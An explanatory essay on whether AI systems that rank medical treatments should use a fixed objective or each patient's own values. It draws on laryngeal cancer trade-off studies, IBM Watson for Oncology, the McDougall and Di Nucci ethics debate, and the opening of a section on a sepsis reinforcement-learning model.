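# Patients' own values and AI treatment recommendations: should the objective be fixed?

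## Preference-sensitive decisions and what a fixed objective is

Patients with cancer of the larynx, or voice box, may have to choose between a longer life and a normal voice. In a total laryngectomy, the surgeon removes the whole larynx, leaving the patient with no natural speech and a permanent opening in the neck to breathe through. Radiation spares the larynx, but for some tumours it has offered a lower chance of survival. Two people with the same tumour at the same stage may weigh those losses differently, so the right treatment may differ between them. Doctors call this a preference-sensitive decision because the options are all medically reasonable and the best one depends on how the patient values the outcomes. Some AI systems now rank treatments for individual patients, and to do so they need a rule for which outcomes count and how much.

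### Speech against survival

*Speech and survival* (McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker, 1981) compared surgery with radiation for stage T3 laryngeal cancer, in which the tumour immobilises the vocal cords but has not spread to neighbouring structures. At that time, about 60% of these patients survived three years after laryngectomy, compared with 30 to 40% after radiation, which left them with normal or nearly normal speech. The researchers interviewed 37 healthy volunteers (12 firefighters and 25 middle and upper managers) to learn how each valued length of life against a voice. *Treatment Priorities in Patients With a History of Laryngeal Cancer* (Upton, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) describes the technique as a time trade-off, in which people say how many years they would give up to live the remainder in better health. From the answers, McNeil and colleagues calculated that about 20% of the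 volunteers would choose radiation, accepting a chance of surviving three years that was 20 to 30 percentage points lower in order to keep their voices.

Within months, Wise, Fried and colleagues (1982) objected in *Speech and Survival* that none of the volunteers had cancer, and that people with a dreaded disease are usually anxious or depressed, which affects their decisions. Later work gives the objection some support. Upton's group had earlier surveyed healthy people, who put most weight on lifespan, then voice, then swallowing. When the group gave a similar survey to 151 people treated for laryngeal cancer, swallowing came first, with 25.7% of the total weight, lifespan second, with 21.5%, and voice fifth, with 9.2%. The comparison is rough because the two surveys differed a little in wording. Still, the 1981 question of speech against survival left out swallowing, the outcome these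 patients cared about most.

Even people who have had the disease disagree. In *Impact of a laryngectomy on quality of life* (1997), researchers asked time trade-off questions of 46 people who had lost the larynx, and 20% would have given up some life expectancy to keep their voice or their earlier quality of life. That matches the 1981 share, although the sample excludes anyone who refused the operation.

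Laccourreye, Malinvaud and colleagues (2012), in *Trade-Off Between Survival and Laryngeal Preservation in Advanced Laryngeal Cancer*, found a much larger share willing to trade. They asked 309 patients at a French ear, nose and throat clinic to imagine having the disease. Of these, 62.5% would give up some chance of cure to keep the larynx, 24.6% would not trade any survival, and the rest could not decide. Part of the gap arises because the French study counted anyone willing to give up even a small chance of cure as a trader, whereas the American volunteers faced a large and definite loss of survival. Those willing to trade in France would give up between 5% of their chance of cure and all of it, with a mean of 33%. Among patients who had decided, none of the characteristics the researchers analysed was associated with willingness to trade or with the amount, so a doctor could not have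 predicted a patient's answer from them.

The medical facts have also changed. Upton and colleagues date the change to a 1991 trial, after which doctors began treating many advanced tumours with chemotherapy and radiation to save the larynx. Patients with T3 tumours may now survive equally well with either approach, while those with the more advanced T4 tumours probably live longer with surgery first. Rehabilitation can also restore a form of speech after laryngectomy. The 1981 survival figures are therefore out of date, but they make the arithmetic of such a choice easy to follow.

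### Utility and a worked example

A utility is a number for how good or bad an outcome is for a particular person, usually on a scale from 0 for death to 1 for full health. Someone who gives life without a voice a utility of 0.8 would be indifferent between that life for certain and a gamble with an 80% chance of life with a voice and a 20% chance of death. The expected utility of a treatment is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome. Under expected utility theory, the best treatment is the one with the highest expected utility.

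Suppose that surgery gives a 60% chance of survival without a voice, and radiation a 40% chance of survival with one. Let life with a voice be worth 1, death 0, and life without a voice some number *q* that differs from patient to patient. Then:

- Surgery: 0.6 × *q* + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6*q*
- Radiation: 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4

Surgery is the better choice only if 0.6*q* is greater than 0.4, that is, if *q* exceeds two thirds.

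| Worth of life without a voice (*q*) | Surgery | Radiation | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | Surgery |
| 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.40 | Surgery |
| two thirds | 0.40 | 0.40 | Equal |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.40 | Radiation |

A system that maximises survival compares 0.6 with 0.4 and ranks surgery first for everyone. Leaving the voice out of the calculation has the same effect as setting *q* to 1, even if the designers never decided that a voice is worth nothing. The omission is harmless for a patient whose *q* is 0.9, because surgery still ranks first, but a patient whose *q* is 0.5 gets a quarter less expected utility from surgery than from radiation.

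The tipping point is the survival rate with radiation divided by the survival rate with surgery. If radiation saves 30% of patients rather than 40%, the tipping point falls to one half, and fewer patients should choose radiation. If the two treatments save equal numbers, as may now be true at stage T3, it rises to 1, and anyone who would rather keep their voice should have radiation, other outcomes aside. The choice therefore depends on how the patient's values compare with a tipping point set by the clinical facts.

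*Quality compared to quantity of life in laryngeal cancer* (Hamilton, Bins and colleagues, 2015) reports the utilities that 114 participants assigned to short descriptions of life after each treatment. On average, they rated a good result of chemoradiotherapy (chemotherapy with radiation) at 0.64 and a good result of laryngectomy at 0.56. They rated poor results at 0.32 and 0.33 respectively, so how well the patient could function afterwards mattered more than which treatment the patient had received. If both treatments in the example have good results, surgery scores higher, at 0.34 to 0.26. If surgery has a poor result and chemoradiotherapy a good one, surgery scores lower, at 0.20 to 0.26. Participants also differed in which treatment they preferred, with 62% choosing chemoradiotherapy and 38% laryngectomy, and a typical participant wanted about two extra years of life before switching.

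The example treats three-year survival as the whole of survival and leaves out swallowing, which matters a great deal given what treated patients told Upton and colleagues. An objective can fail by giving an outcome the wrong weight or by omitting it entirely.

### When the patient's values change the answer, and when they do not

If surgery had saved the voice as well as more lives, it would have been better on every count that matters, and no value of *q* could have changed the ranking. Few real decisions are this clear, but some come close. *Preference-sensitive care*, a brief from the Dartmouth Atlas Project, a research group that maps how medical practice varies across the United States, uses hip fracture as its example. The patient is in great pain, the diagnosis is nearly always certain, and surgical repair is the accepted treatment everywhere, so repair rates differ little between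 regions. Rates of knee replacement vary almost four times as much, and rates of back surgery more than seven times as much, because doctors disagree about who should have these operations and when.

Guideline writers have a practical test for distinguishing the two kinds of decision. In GRADE, a system for rating medical evidence and recommendations, a panel makes a strong recommendation when it believes that all or almost all informed people would make the same choice. It makes a weak or conditional one when it believes that most would, but a substantial number would not. Andrews, Guyatt and colleagues (2013), in *GRADE guidelines*, illustrate the strong kind with folate supplements before and during pregnancy. Folate helps prevent catastrophic defects in the baby's spine and brain, costs little and has no proven adverse effects. They illustrate the weak kind with chemotherapy after surgery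 for early breast cancer. Most women would accept it, but an appreciable number would refuse because they think a small gain in survival does not justify the side effects. Guyatt, Vandvik and colleagues (2025), in *Core GRADE 7*, keep the distinction and add that panels should in general reserve strong recommendations for evidence of high or moderate certainty.

How preference-sensitive a decision is depends on how much patients' values would lead them to choose differently, not on whether the outcomes involve a trade-off. If radiation in the laryngeal example saved only 10% of patients, the tipping point would fall to one sixth, and only someone who thought life without a voice barely better than death should choose radiation. The decision would still involve a trade-off, but nearly everyone would make the same choice, so a recommendation based on survival alone would seldom be wrong.

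A decision can be preference-sensitive because the evidence is thin or because each option is better in some ways and worse in others, and definitions do not always distinguish these reasons. In 2010 the US Congress wrote a definition into the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare § 299b–36*. It covers care for which the clinical evidence "does not clearly support one treatment option", so that the appropriate course depends on the patient's values. More research would settle only some of these decisions, although a narrow reading of the definition suggests it would settle them all. In early breast cancer, trials have found about the same survival whether the surgeon removes the whole breast (mastectomy) or only the tumour (lumpectomy). The patient must still choose between losing a breast and accepting further treatment and the risk that the cancer will return in the same place.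 Better data or a more accurate predictive model can reduce uncertainty about these outcomes, but neither can determine how much keeping the breast matters to the patient.

### Predictions and objectives

A prediction is an estimate of what will happen, such as that 60% of patients will survive an operation and 40% will survive a course of radiation. An objective is the quantity a system uses to rank treatments, so it determines what counts as best. Yu, Healey and colleagues (2024), in *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values*, trace this distinction to the decision analysts of the 1950s, who separated the probability of an event from the value someone attaches to it. In the laryngeal example, the survival rates are predictions and *q* is part of the objective. A system could predict survival perfectly and still recommend the wrong treatment to a patient whose *q* is 0.5.

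Andrews and colleagues describe two panels of human experts in one guideline project that relied on the same trial but made opposite recommendations. Both considered whether patients with diseased arteries should take aspirin or clopidogrel, a more expensive drug. The stroke panel chose clopidogrel and stated that it placed a high value on a small reduction in strokes and a low value on saving money. The panel for diseases of the limb arteries chose aspirin and stated the opposite values. Andrews and colleagues consider both recommendations appropriate, given those values. Because each panel stated its values, a reader who disagrees can see where they differ and act on that difference.

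Those involved in a single patient's treatment can also accept the same forecast and still disagree about what to prescribe. Yu and colleagues imagine a 14-year-old boy, short but not abnormally so, who might take growth hormone. The doctor may weigh the rare harms of two years of daily injections against little or no gain in height. The boy may think even the possibility of two centimetres is worth it, and the insurer and the drug company have interests of their own.

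Predictions also involve value judgements. Yu and colleagues give the example of the standard equation for estimating kidney function from a blood test, whose developers had to choose whose data to fit, which inputs to allow and how much error to accept. Until 2021, guidelines recommended an adjustment for race, which made the estimates more accurate but raised fears that Black patients would wait longer to qualify for a transplant. A national task force then recommended a version without race, to balance accuracy against equity. The line between prediction and objective is therefore less sharp in practice than in the arithmetic, but it is still useful because the two go wrong in different ways and need different fixes.

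A fixed objective has weights that somebody has set in advance and that are the same for every patient. The simplest example is survival alone, and there is some reason to choose it. In *Assessment of Patient Expectations and Preferences Following OPHL*, a study of 71 people who had lost part of the larynx, 98.6% named cure among their priorities and 83.1% named living as long as possible, ahead of keeping their natural voice. These answers show what patients want, but not what they would give up if they could not have all of it.

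A more elaborate formula can be just as fixed. Asking every patient takes time, so analysts often use average utilities from population surveys, and a designer could set *q* to such an average instead of 1. The ranking would then take account of the voice, but it would use the same *q* for a patient who dreads silence and one who hardly minds it.

A doctor can fix the objective without a computer. The Dartmouth Atlas Project reports that in the early 1990s about 48% of older women with early breast cancer in Elyria, Ohio, had lumpectomies, compared with less than 12% in Columbus and about 1% in Rapid City, South Dakota. It is very unlikely that women's wishes differed that much between towns. A reporter who went to Rapid City found that one surgeon, a strong advocate of mastectomy, performed nearly all the breast cancer surgery there and did not offer lumpectomy. That surgeon had fixed the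 weights for a whole region, and a widely used program could do the same for many more patients.

### Shared decision-making and the source of the weights

The usual answer to the Rapid City problem is shared decision-making, in which the clinician brings the evidence, the patient brings their values, and the two choose together. This approach is based on the idea that medical decisions involve values as well as clinical information, so the best treatment can differ between patients in the same clinical situation.

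*Shared Decision Making* (Elwyn, Frosch and colleagues, 2012) describes three steps. The clinician first explains that there is a choice, then describes the options, often with a decision aid (a tool that sets out the options and their outcomes), and then helps the patient work out what matters most. Many people have never thought about life without a voice, so Elwyn and colleagues treat the patient's first reaction as a starting point and want the patient to form a preference after understanding what each option would involve.

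Clinicians do not reliably guess these preferences. Mulley, Trimble and Elwyn (2012), in *Stop the silent misdiagnosis*, cite research on breast cancer patients considering chemotherapy. Doctors believed that 96% of these patients would rate living as long as possible a top priority, but only 59% did. In the 1997 laryngectomy study, care providers instead underestimated how much patients valued survival. Of the 13 providers, 46% thought their patients would accept a shorter life to keep the larynx, more than double the share of patients who would. That sample is tiny, but the two results together suggest that no single correction, such as telling every doctor to give survival less weight, would fix both errors.

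These mistakes are also hard to notice. Mulley and colleagues describe a hypothetical patient, Susan, who is 78 and has heart failure. She accepts a mastectomy on her doctor's advice, then bitterly regrets it after talking to a friend who chose hormone therapy instead, expecting to die of something else first. The diagnosis was correct and the surgery went well, so nobody records an error. An AI system that learned only from survival and surgical complications would count her case as a success.

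Any system that ranks treatments has to get its weights from somewhere, and so does any clinician who recommends one. The possible sources are these:

- The designer sets them before the patient arrives.
- The patient supplies them by answering questions, a process known as elicitation.
- A person or a program predicts them from data about the patient or about similar people.
- The clinician and the patient work them out together, with the system predicting outcomes and leaving the ranking to them.

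## IBM Watson for Oncology: ranking cancer treatments by survival

In the second half of the 2010s, IBM supplied hospitals with Watson for Oncology, a program that ranked treatments for individual cancer patients. Its designers had chosen the objective for these rankings in advance, and ethicists began to debate whether they should have. IBM has since sold its health unit, but the debate applies to any program that ranks treatments.

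### How the program ranked treatments

IBM's Watson computer became famous in 2011 for beating two former champions on the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* Two years later, The ASCO Post's *IBM's Watson Goes Through Basic Training in Oncology* reported that Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center, a specialist hospital in New York, was using anonymized records of past patients to teach the system what to look for in a case. Doctors would then get a list of treatment options with a confidence rating for each. At first the list would cover mainly chemotherapy, with no advice on surgery or radiation, so it could not have helped anyone choose between laryngectomy and radiation. Mark Kris, the oncologist who led the hospital's side of the project, said that such tools provide advice, and that doctor and patient would decide together with the patient's wishes in mind. He expected them to consider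 those wishes after the program had produced its list.

Di Nucci, Jensen and Tupasela's *Ethics of medical AI* reproduces a description of the finished program written by Rosalind McDougall, a bioethicist at the University of Melbourne. The program took the patient's age, sex, test results, other illnesses, and type and stage of cancer from the medical record, and the doctor checked these details and added anything missing. The program then drew on more than 300 journals, more than 200 textbooks and its training by the New York oncologists to sort the treatments into three coloured lists. According to *Real world study for the concordance between IBM Watson for Oncology* (2020), green treatments were recommended on strong evidence, amber treatments were suitable alternatives that the doctor might consider, and red treatments were not recommended, because they were unsafe for this patient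 or because strong evidence counted against them.

According to McDougall, the program ranked the options by statistics on disease-free survival. Information on side effects such as vomiting and anaemia was available separately. *Using Artificial Intelligence (Watson for Oncology) for Treatment Recommendations Amongst Chinese Patients* (2018) reports that once the doctor selected a treatment, the program showed its survival rate and how often it caused side effects. A doctor could therefore look up the risk of nausea, but the order of the list did not depend on how much the patient minded it.

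McDougall also describes the value behind the ranking as "maximising lifespan", which differs from disease-free survival. Disease-free survival is the time patients live without the cancer coming back, while lifespan is the total time they live, with or without cancer. Suppose patients on drug A typically relapse after five years and die after eight, while patients on drug B relapse after three years, respond to further treatment and die after nine. Ranking by disease-free survival puts A first, and ranking by lifespan puts B first. A patient could reasonably prefer either drug, since two more years without a relapse may be worth more to someone than one more year of life. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* (2024) repeats the claim that the program ranked treatments by length of life. McDougall's argument does not depend on which description is right, because in both cases the program ranks treatments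 by the same quantity for every patient.

A Korean study suggests that Watson did not rank treatments by disease-free survival alone. *Early experience with Watson for oncology in Korean patients with colorectal cancer* (Kim, Woo and colleagues, 2019) compared the program's advice for 69 patients with that of their hospital's specialists. For patients over 70, the program did not recommend oxaliplatin, a chemotherapy drug that can damage the nerves in the hands and feet, so side effects did influence its recommendations. This could reflect a prediction that older patients suffer more damage or gain less from the drug, or a judgement that the damage is not worth the gain. Outsiders could not tell which, because IBM kept the scoring method confidential. Either way, a 72-year-old violinist would have received the same advice as a 72-year-old who would gladly accept numb fingers for a better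 chance of cure.

The patient details that Kim and colleagues report entering are all clinical, such as mutations, earlier treatment and the number of lymph nodes examined. The only preferences they mention among the information the program gathered are Memorial Sloan Kettering's treatment preferences.

### How it fared

Researchers mostly tested the program by measuring how often its advice matched that of a hospital's own specialists. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*, a systematic review from July 2026, covers 26 such studies from five countries. Agreement ranged from about 23% to 96% and was generally lower for older patients and advanced disease.

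These figures depend heavily on what counts as a match. Many studies counted the program as agreeing with the specialists if their choice was on either its green or its amber list. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) used this definition when it pooled nine studies with 2,463 patients. In the Korean study, the specialists' choice was on the green list for 46.4% of patients, and adding the amber list raised the figure to 87.0%. Some of the disagreement was due to cost. For advanced rectal cancer, both the program and the specialists recommended the drug regorafenib, but some patients received an older treatment because regorafenib was expensive and Korea's national insurance did not cover it.

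Di Nucci and colleagues point out that agreement with doctors cannot show that a program is better than they are, since a better program would sometimes have to disagree with them. At most, agreement supports using the program to save doctors' time. Agreement also cannot show whether the advice suited the patient. If a program had recommended a mastectomy for Susan, the 78-year-old who came to regret hers, its recommendation would have counted as agreeing with her doctor's.

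In 2017 the medical news site STAT investigated Watson for Oncology and concluded that it created no new knowledge and was artificially intelligent only in a rudimentary sense, as quoted by the blog Respectful Insolence (2017). STAT compared it to the Mechanical Turk, an eighteenth-century chess machine with a person hidden inside. Di Nucci and colleagues write that in 2018 several news outlets reported on internal IBM documents suggesting that the program had often given "unsafe and incorrect" advice. Rigshospitalet, a large hospital in Copenhagen, tried the program and declined to adopt it, partly because its recommendations agreed too little with those of the hospital's doctors. South Korean hospitals that had measured agreement of around 40% also turned it down.

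In January 2022 IBM announced the sale of its health data business to an investment firm, Francisco Partners. According to AIwire's *IBM Watson Health Finally Sold by IBM After 11 Months of Rumors* (2022), the unit made no profit on a reported $1 billion in annual revenue. IBM's announcement did not name Watson for Oncology among the assets. An observer quoted by TechTarget blamed early missteps, especially in cancer care, for setbacks from which the business never recovered. Francisco Partners completed the purchase that summer and named the new company Merative, according to Imaging Technology News (2022). The case against the program's fixed objective is an ethical one. The program's failure is not evidence that the objective harmed patients, since the complaints were about unsafe advice, poor agreement and lost money.

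### McDougall's argument

McDougall made that case in the *Journal of Medical Ethics* in 2019. It has three premises:

1. The best treatment for a patient depends on that patient's values.
2. The program's ranking rests on one value, which is the same for every patient and largely hidden.
3. Respect for autonomy, meaning a person's right to make decisions about their own life, requires the patient's values to drive the ranking. It is not enough for the patient to react to a ranking that already exists.

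She concludes that such programs threaten shared decision-making. Medicine spent decades moving away from "doctor knows best", and she fears "computer knows best" could replace it.

The first premise is the idea behind shared decision-making, and few people in this debate dispute it, at least for preference-sensitive decisions. For example, one patient with a terminal illness may choose more chemotherapy, while another may choose palliative care, which aims at comfort.

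The second premise claims that the value is both generic and covert. The Korean findings on oxaliplatin complicate the idea of a single value, but they support the claim that the weights were generic. "Covert" is a little strong if doctors could see the survival figures, though they could not see that someone had chosen to give survival priority. McDougall worries that doctors and patients will think the computer has worked out the right answer, when it has suggested a treatment based on one set of priorities. A notice beside the list could correct that impression, much as value labels might for today's language models, but the order of the list would still be the same for everyone.

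The third premise is the most contested. One objection is that doctor and patient can discuss the list afterwards and choose something lower down, and IBM promoted the program in this way. Fortune (2016) described a demonstration where the presenter said the doctor could turn the tablet round so that the patient could choose what was right for them. IBM also published a post by an oncologist at Manipal Hospitals, an Indian hospital group that had adopted the program. One of the oncologist's patients wanted the best treatment that would not cause hair loss or nausea, because her daughter was getting married the next month. The oncologist used her case to argue that finding the right treatment takes a team of people as well as technology.

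McDougall accepts that patients may get full information at this stage, but says the process is fundamentally different from shared decision-making. She argues that the patient's values should be "a primary parameter, not a secondary consideration", and that discussing them as a reaction to a ranked list diminishes the patient's role. She concedes that doctors often fall short of shared decision-making without any computer, but thinks designers of new technology should still aim for it.

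This answer partly restates the premise and leaves open what could go wrong when a patient reacts to a list. A patient with laryngeal cancer who dreads losing their voice can still choose radiation, even if surgery comes first on the screen. But a green label backed by a famous hospital may discourage the patient from asking about the amber options, and the doctor may never open the page on side effects. The treatment the patient would have preferred may be on the red list, or not listed at all. These risks are plausible, but they depend on how people behave, and McDougall supports them with a conceptual argument, not an experiment.

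She could instead say that ranking someone's options by values that are not theirs is disrespectful, even if they end up with the treatment they would have chosen anyway. This objection would not need an experiment to support it, but it would also apply to any doctor who begins a consultation by recommending surgery.

### Di Nucci's objections and McDougall's reply

The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci replied to McDougall in the same journal with *Should we be afraid of medical AI?* (2019), which raises three objections.

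He first accuses McDougall of confusing AI with machine learning. He uses "AI" to mean machines that imitate the creative things only humans were thought able to do, and "machine learning" to mean programs that learn from large data sets to do what humans lack the time or capacity for. He says Watson is at best machine learning, and that calling it AI makes it sound more threatening than it is. This does little to weaken McDougall's argument, because none of her premises is about how the program works. A printed table that ranked treatments by disease-free survival would raise the same problem. Even "machine learning" may be too generous, since the 2026 systematic review describes a knowledge base curated by experts, with only limited machine learning.

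His second objection is that McDougall underestimates personalised medicine. He agrees that Watson must take patients' values into account, but argues that machine learning is well placed to do this, and certainly better placed than overworked oncologists. The objection is fair in that a general argument about AI should not rest on one version of one company's product. But McDougall was describing what the program did at the time, and she too wanted later systems to use patients' values.

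Di Nucci also moves quickly from personalising predictions to personalising the objective. Big data might make a patient's survival forecast more accurate, but predicting how much that patient would mind losing their voice is a separate task, and possibly a hard one, given the results of Laccourreye and colleagues.

Di Nucci's third objection is that McDougall confuses advice with decisions. Watson gives the doctor evidence-based advice, and the doctor and patient then decide. He argues that respect for autonomy requires the patient to take part in the decision, but not in producing the advice. Human doctors have always been able to pressure patients by how they present options, he adds, and he hopes the supposed neutrality of algorithms might reduce this problem. He also suggests that adding the patient's values to the calculation could make the advice opaque and "not purely medical", and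 so a poor basis for shared decision-making.

This is the strongest of the three, because advising does differ from deciding. But a ranking by survival was never purely medical. In the laryngeal example, it took a value judgement as well as the evidence on survival rates to put surgery first on survival alone. Drawing the line between green and amber involves a similar judgement, as does setting any decision threshold, the probability of disease or benefit above which a system recommends action.

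The worry about opacity is stronger. If a program combines evidence and values in one score, a doctor who sees surgery ranked second cannot tell whether the evidence for it is weak or the patient dreads it. A designer could avoid this by showing the predictions and the patient's weights separately. The worry is also somewhat at odds with the second objection, in which Di Nucci praises machine learning for its ability to include patients' values.

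McDougall (2019), in *No we shouldn't be afraid of medical AI*, rejects Di Nucci's portrayal of her as a "technoapocalyptic" thinker. She replies that systems like Watson create both risks and opportunities for shared decision-making, and that bioethicists should engage critically with them as they develop. Her original article supports her reply, since much of it describes how a better design could prompt doctors and patients to talk about goals they now often leave undiscussed.

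Di Nucci later moved closer to her position. In a chapter written with Jensen and Tupasela, he argues that a program that recommends treatments must be transparent about its measure of a good outcome as well as its evidence. Doctors and patients have long disagreed about whether disease-free survival should always be the goal. When IBM builds that goal into the ranking, the company makes one side of the disagreement the default. Di Nucci and his colleagues warn against choosing a measure merely because a computer can easily handle it. They also blur the line between advice and decisions by describing a continuum of uses, from giving the program very little influence to giving it full control over which treatment to recommend. A doctor who answers a patient's question with "It's what Watson recommends" has already given the program more than minimal influence.

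### Value-flexible design

McDougall's remedy is value-flexible design, in which the individual patient's values can drive the ranking. She based the idea on value-sensitive design, an established method for considering human values throughout a technology's development. Value-sensitive design combines three kinds of investigation: conceptual (identifying whom the technology affects and which values are at stake), empirical (studying the setting in which people will use it), and technical (building a system that supports those values).

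McDougall objects that people who use this method mostly look for values that a whole community or profession shares. For example, one proposal for care robots builds in attentiveness, responsibility, competence and reciprocity, values meant to suit care in general. A program built on shared values would still have a fixed objective, whereas value-flexible design leaves the weights open until the program is used with a particular patient.

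The oxaliplatin case shows what this would change. Suppose, with invented figures, that 75% of patients who do without the drug are alive and free of cancer after five years. With the drug the figure is 80%, but 30% of those survivors have lasting numbness in their hands. Let disease-free life without numbness be worth 1, disease-free life with numbness *n*, and relapse or death 0, a simplification that treats the two as equally bad. Then:

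- With the drug: 0.8 × (0.7 + 0.3*n*) = 0.56 + 0.24*n*
- Without the drug: 0.75

The drug is the better choice if *n* is above about 0.79. A program that ranks by disease-free survival puts the drug first for everyone, and a rule against it for people over 70 excludes all of them, whatever their *n*. A value-flexible program would get *n* from each patient. It would put the drug first for someone whose *n* is 0.9, because the drug then scores 0.78 against 0.75 for the alternative. It would put the drug second for the violinist, whose *n* might be 0.6, which would lower the drug's score to 0.70.

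As a precedent, McDougall cites software that Alan Borning and colleagues designed for urban planning, where residents, developers and officials often want incompatible things. The designers separated the values they wanted the simulation itself to support from the values that mattered to only some of the people involved. They wanted the software to be neutral about the second kind. It would let people state what mattered most to them and then judge each plan by those values. Medicine is easier in one respect, because a city must eventually adopt a single plan, while two patients with the same tumour can have different treatments. It is harder in another, because people usually know what they think about traffic, but a newly diagnosed patient may never have thought about living with numb hands.

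McDougall leaves the practical questions open. She asks how such a system would work in the clinic and whether it could overcome the known barriers to shared decision-making, follow a patient whose priorities change as the illness progresses, or help when doctor and patient disagree. She says what a program should achieve, but not how to ask patients about their values or turn the answers into weights.

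### Value congruence as a test

In *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility* (2021), Debrabander and Mertes try to make the dispute more precise, starting from the philosopher Jonathan Pugh's account of autonomy. In *Autonomy, Rationality, and Contemporary Bioethics*, Pugh bases autonomy on the different roles of rational beliefs and rational desires, and distinguishes the capacity to decide from the freedom to act. Debrabander and Mertes call these decisional and practical autonomy. They argue that how Watson presents its results might affect decisional autonomy, while how it produces knowledge might affect practical autonomy.

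A patient who thinks that green means "best for me", when it means "best for disease-free survival", is deciding on a false belief, which a clearer screen might correct. But if the program gathers evidence only on treatments that prolong survival, a patient who has a different goal may understand the screen perfectly and still have no good way to pursue it.

Debrabander and Mertes also propose a way to measure the program's effect on autonomy. Researchers who evaluate decision aids already measure value congruence, which is how closely the chosen option matches what the patient said mattered. They could use the same measure to test whether patients whose doctors use a program like Watson end up with treatments that fit their values more or less often than other patients do. The result would be evidence for or against McDougall's third premise. If patients who react to a ranked list choose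 treatments that fit their values as well as those chosen by patients who start from their own values, the order of the list does little practical harm.

Value congruence can be low even when a program and the specialists agree completely. Suppose 100 patients face the choice about oxaliplatin, and *n* is above 0.79 for 60 of them and below it for 40. If the program puts the drug on the green list, the specialists agree, and all 100 patients take it, value congruence is only 60%.

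One weakness of the measure is that a patient who sees the green list first may come to say that survival matters most, and would then count as congruent. Researchers would therefore need to ask patients about their values before showing them the ranking. Even then, a mismatch with the earlier answer is not always a failure, because a patient might change their mind for good reasons after learning more.

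Debrabander and Mertes also relate value flexibility to the three investigations of value-sensitive design. They use Pugh's account for the conceptual investigation and value congruence for the empirical one, and for the technical one they identify several ways to build autonomy into the program. On this reading, a designer can use value-sensitive design, the older method, to pursue McDougall's aim, provided that the value the design supports is each patient's ability to decide by their own standards.

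### When knowing the objective is not enough

Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2024), in *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)*, argue that it is not enough for a doctor to know what a program optimises and compare that with what the patient wants. They imagine Alice, who has advanced cancer and only months to live. Her granddaughter is due in about six months, and Alice wants to be there for the birth. Her doctor, Bob, uses a program that recommends palliative care, but he thinks chemotherapy would suit her better. On average, the program's recommendations lead to better medical outcomes than doctors' unaided judgement. Bob knows that the program maximises quality-adjusted life-years, which count each year of life in proportion to its quality, but he does not know why it recommended palliative care.

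Alice wants more time and the program gives weight to comfort, so Bob might decide to ignore it. The trouble is that Alice's preference is conditional. She wants chemotherapy if it will keep her alive until the birth and if she can bear the side effects. If either condition fails, she would rather have palliative care. Suppose, again with invented figures, that palliative care would give her four months at a quality of 0.8, or 3.2 quality-adjusted months. The program's forecast for chemotherapy might be any of these:

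| Forecast for chemotherapy | Quality-adjusted months | What Alice would choose |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months at a quality of 0.4 | 2.8 | Chemotherapy, because she would live to see the birth |
| 5 months at a quality of 0.6 | 3.0 | Palliative care, because she would miss the birth anyway |
| 7 months at a quality of 0.1 | 0.7 | Palliative care, because the suffering would be too great |

All three totals are below 3.2, so the program recommends palliative care every time. That advice is wrong for Alice in the first case and right in the other two. Bob knows the program's objective and Alice's wishes but can't tell which case he is in, so if he follows or overrules the program based only on its objective, he is guessing on her behalf.

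An objective that sounded closer to Alice's wishes would not solve the problem. A program that maximised length of life would recommend chemotherapy in the second case because she would live five months instead of four, although Alice does not value an extra month of illness that ends before the birth.

This is also a problem for value-flexible design. A program could ask Alice how much she values length of life against comfort, but no single weight captures a preference that depends on reaching a particular date. Muralidharan and colleagues argue that a questionnaire long enough to cover every such condition would be impractical, while a short standard one would miss many of them. Answers can also go out of date, for instance if a patient refuses six more months of suffering and then learns that her daughter is pregnant.

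They propose that a second program should generate reasons for the first program's recommendation. In Alice's case, the reason might be that chemotherapy would extend her life by only six months and moderately reduce its quality. Bob would check this against the medical facts, and Alice could answer that six more months is exactly what she wants. She would then reject the recommendation, knowing why it did not suit her. The program would need only a rough estimate of her values, because she could correct it.

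Muralidharan and colleagues think patients are entitled to such reasons even when the advice is right. They imagine a doctor who tells a patient, "Trust me, I have known you for the past thirty years", and then names the treatment that fits her values. She has good grounds to believe the doctor, but the doctor has still taken over a decision that belongs to her.

More controversially, they hold that the reasons need not describe how the first program reached its answer. They imagine a patient called Hal, whose program recommended palliative care partly because he plays badminton, which happened to correlate with that recommendation in its training data. An accurate account of the calculation would only confuse him, but a sound argument that palliative care suits him, given the side effects of chemotherapy and his love of food, would help him decide, even if the program never used that argument.

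That may be acceptable for arguments about values, but it is risky for forecasts. Alice's decision depends on whether chemotherapy will give her about six months. If the second program produces that figure because it sounds plausible, while the first program's recommendation was based on a much shorter survival time, she will choose chemotherapy in the hope of seeing a birth, but will die before it. Bob is supposed to catch such errors, but he is least able to check the program where its judgement is better than his, which is also where it is most useful. Alice most needs an honest forecast of how long she would live with each treatment and how she would feel. She could then choose for herself, whatever the program recommended.

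## Sepsis: the case for a single target of survival

If a fixed objective is defensible for any illness, it should be defensible for sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Alice could tell her doctor about the grandchild she hoped to meet, but a patient in intensive care with sepsis often cannot say anything. Sepsis can progress to septic shock, in which fluids given through a drip no longer keep blood pressure up and doctors add vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. *Artificial intelligence in health care* puts hospital mortality from septic shock at over 40%. Treatment also cannot wait for a long conversation. In a trial by Peake, Macdonald and colleagues (2026), researchers assigned patients to a treatment a median of about two hours after arrival at the emergency department, under rules that let patients opt out or consent afterwards.

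### The AI Clinician

Doctors disagree about how much fluid to give in sepsis and when to start vasopressors. Too little fluid can leave the organs short of blood, and too much can flood the lungs. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) tried to find the best doses with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns which sequence of actions earns the most reward. Their program, the AI Clinician, learned from the records of 17,083 intensive care admissions at one Boston hospital. They then tested it on 79,073 admissions at 128 other American hospitals.

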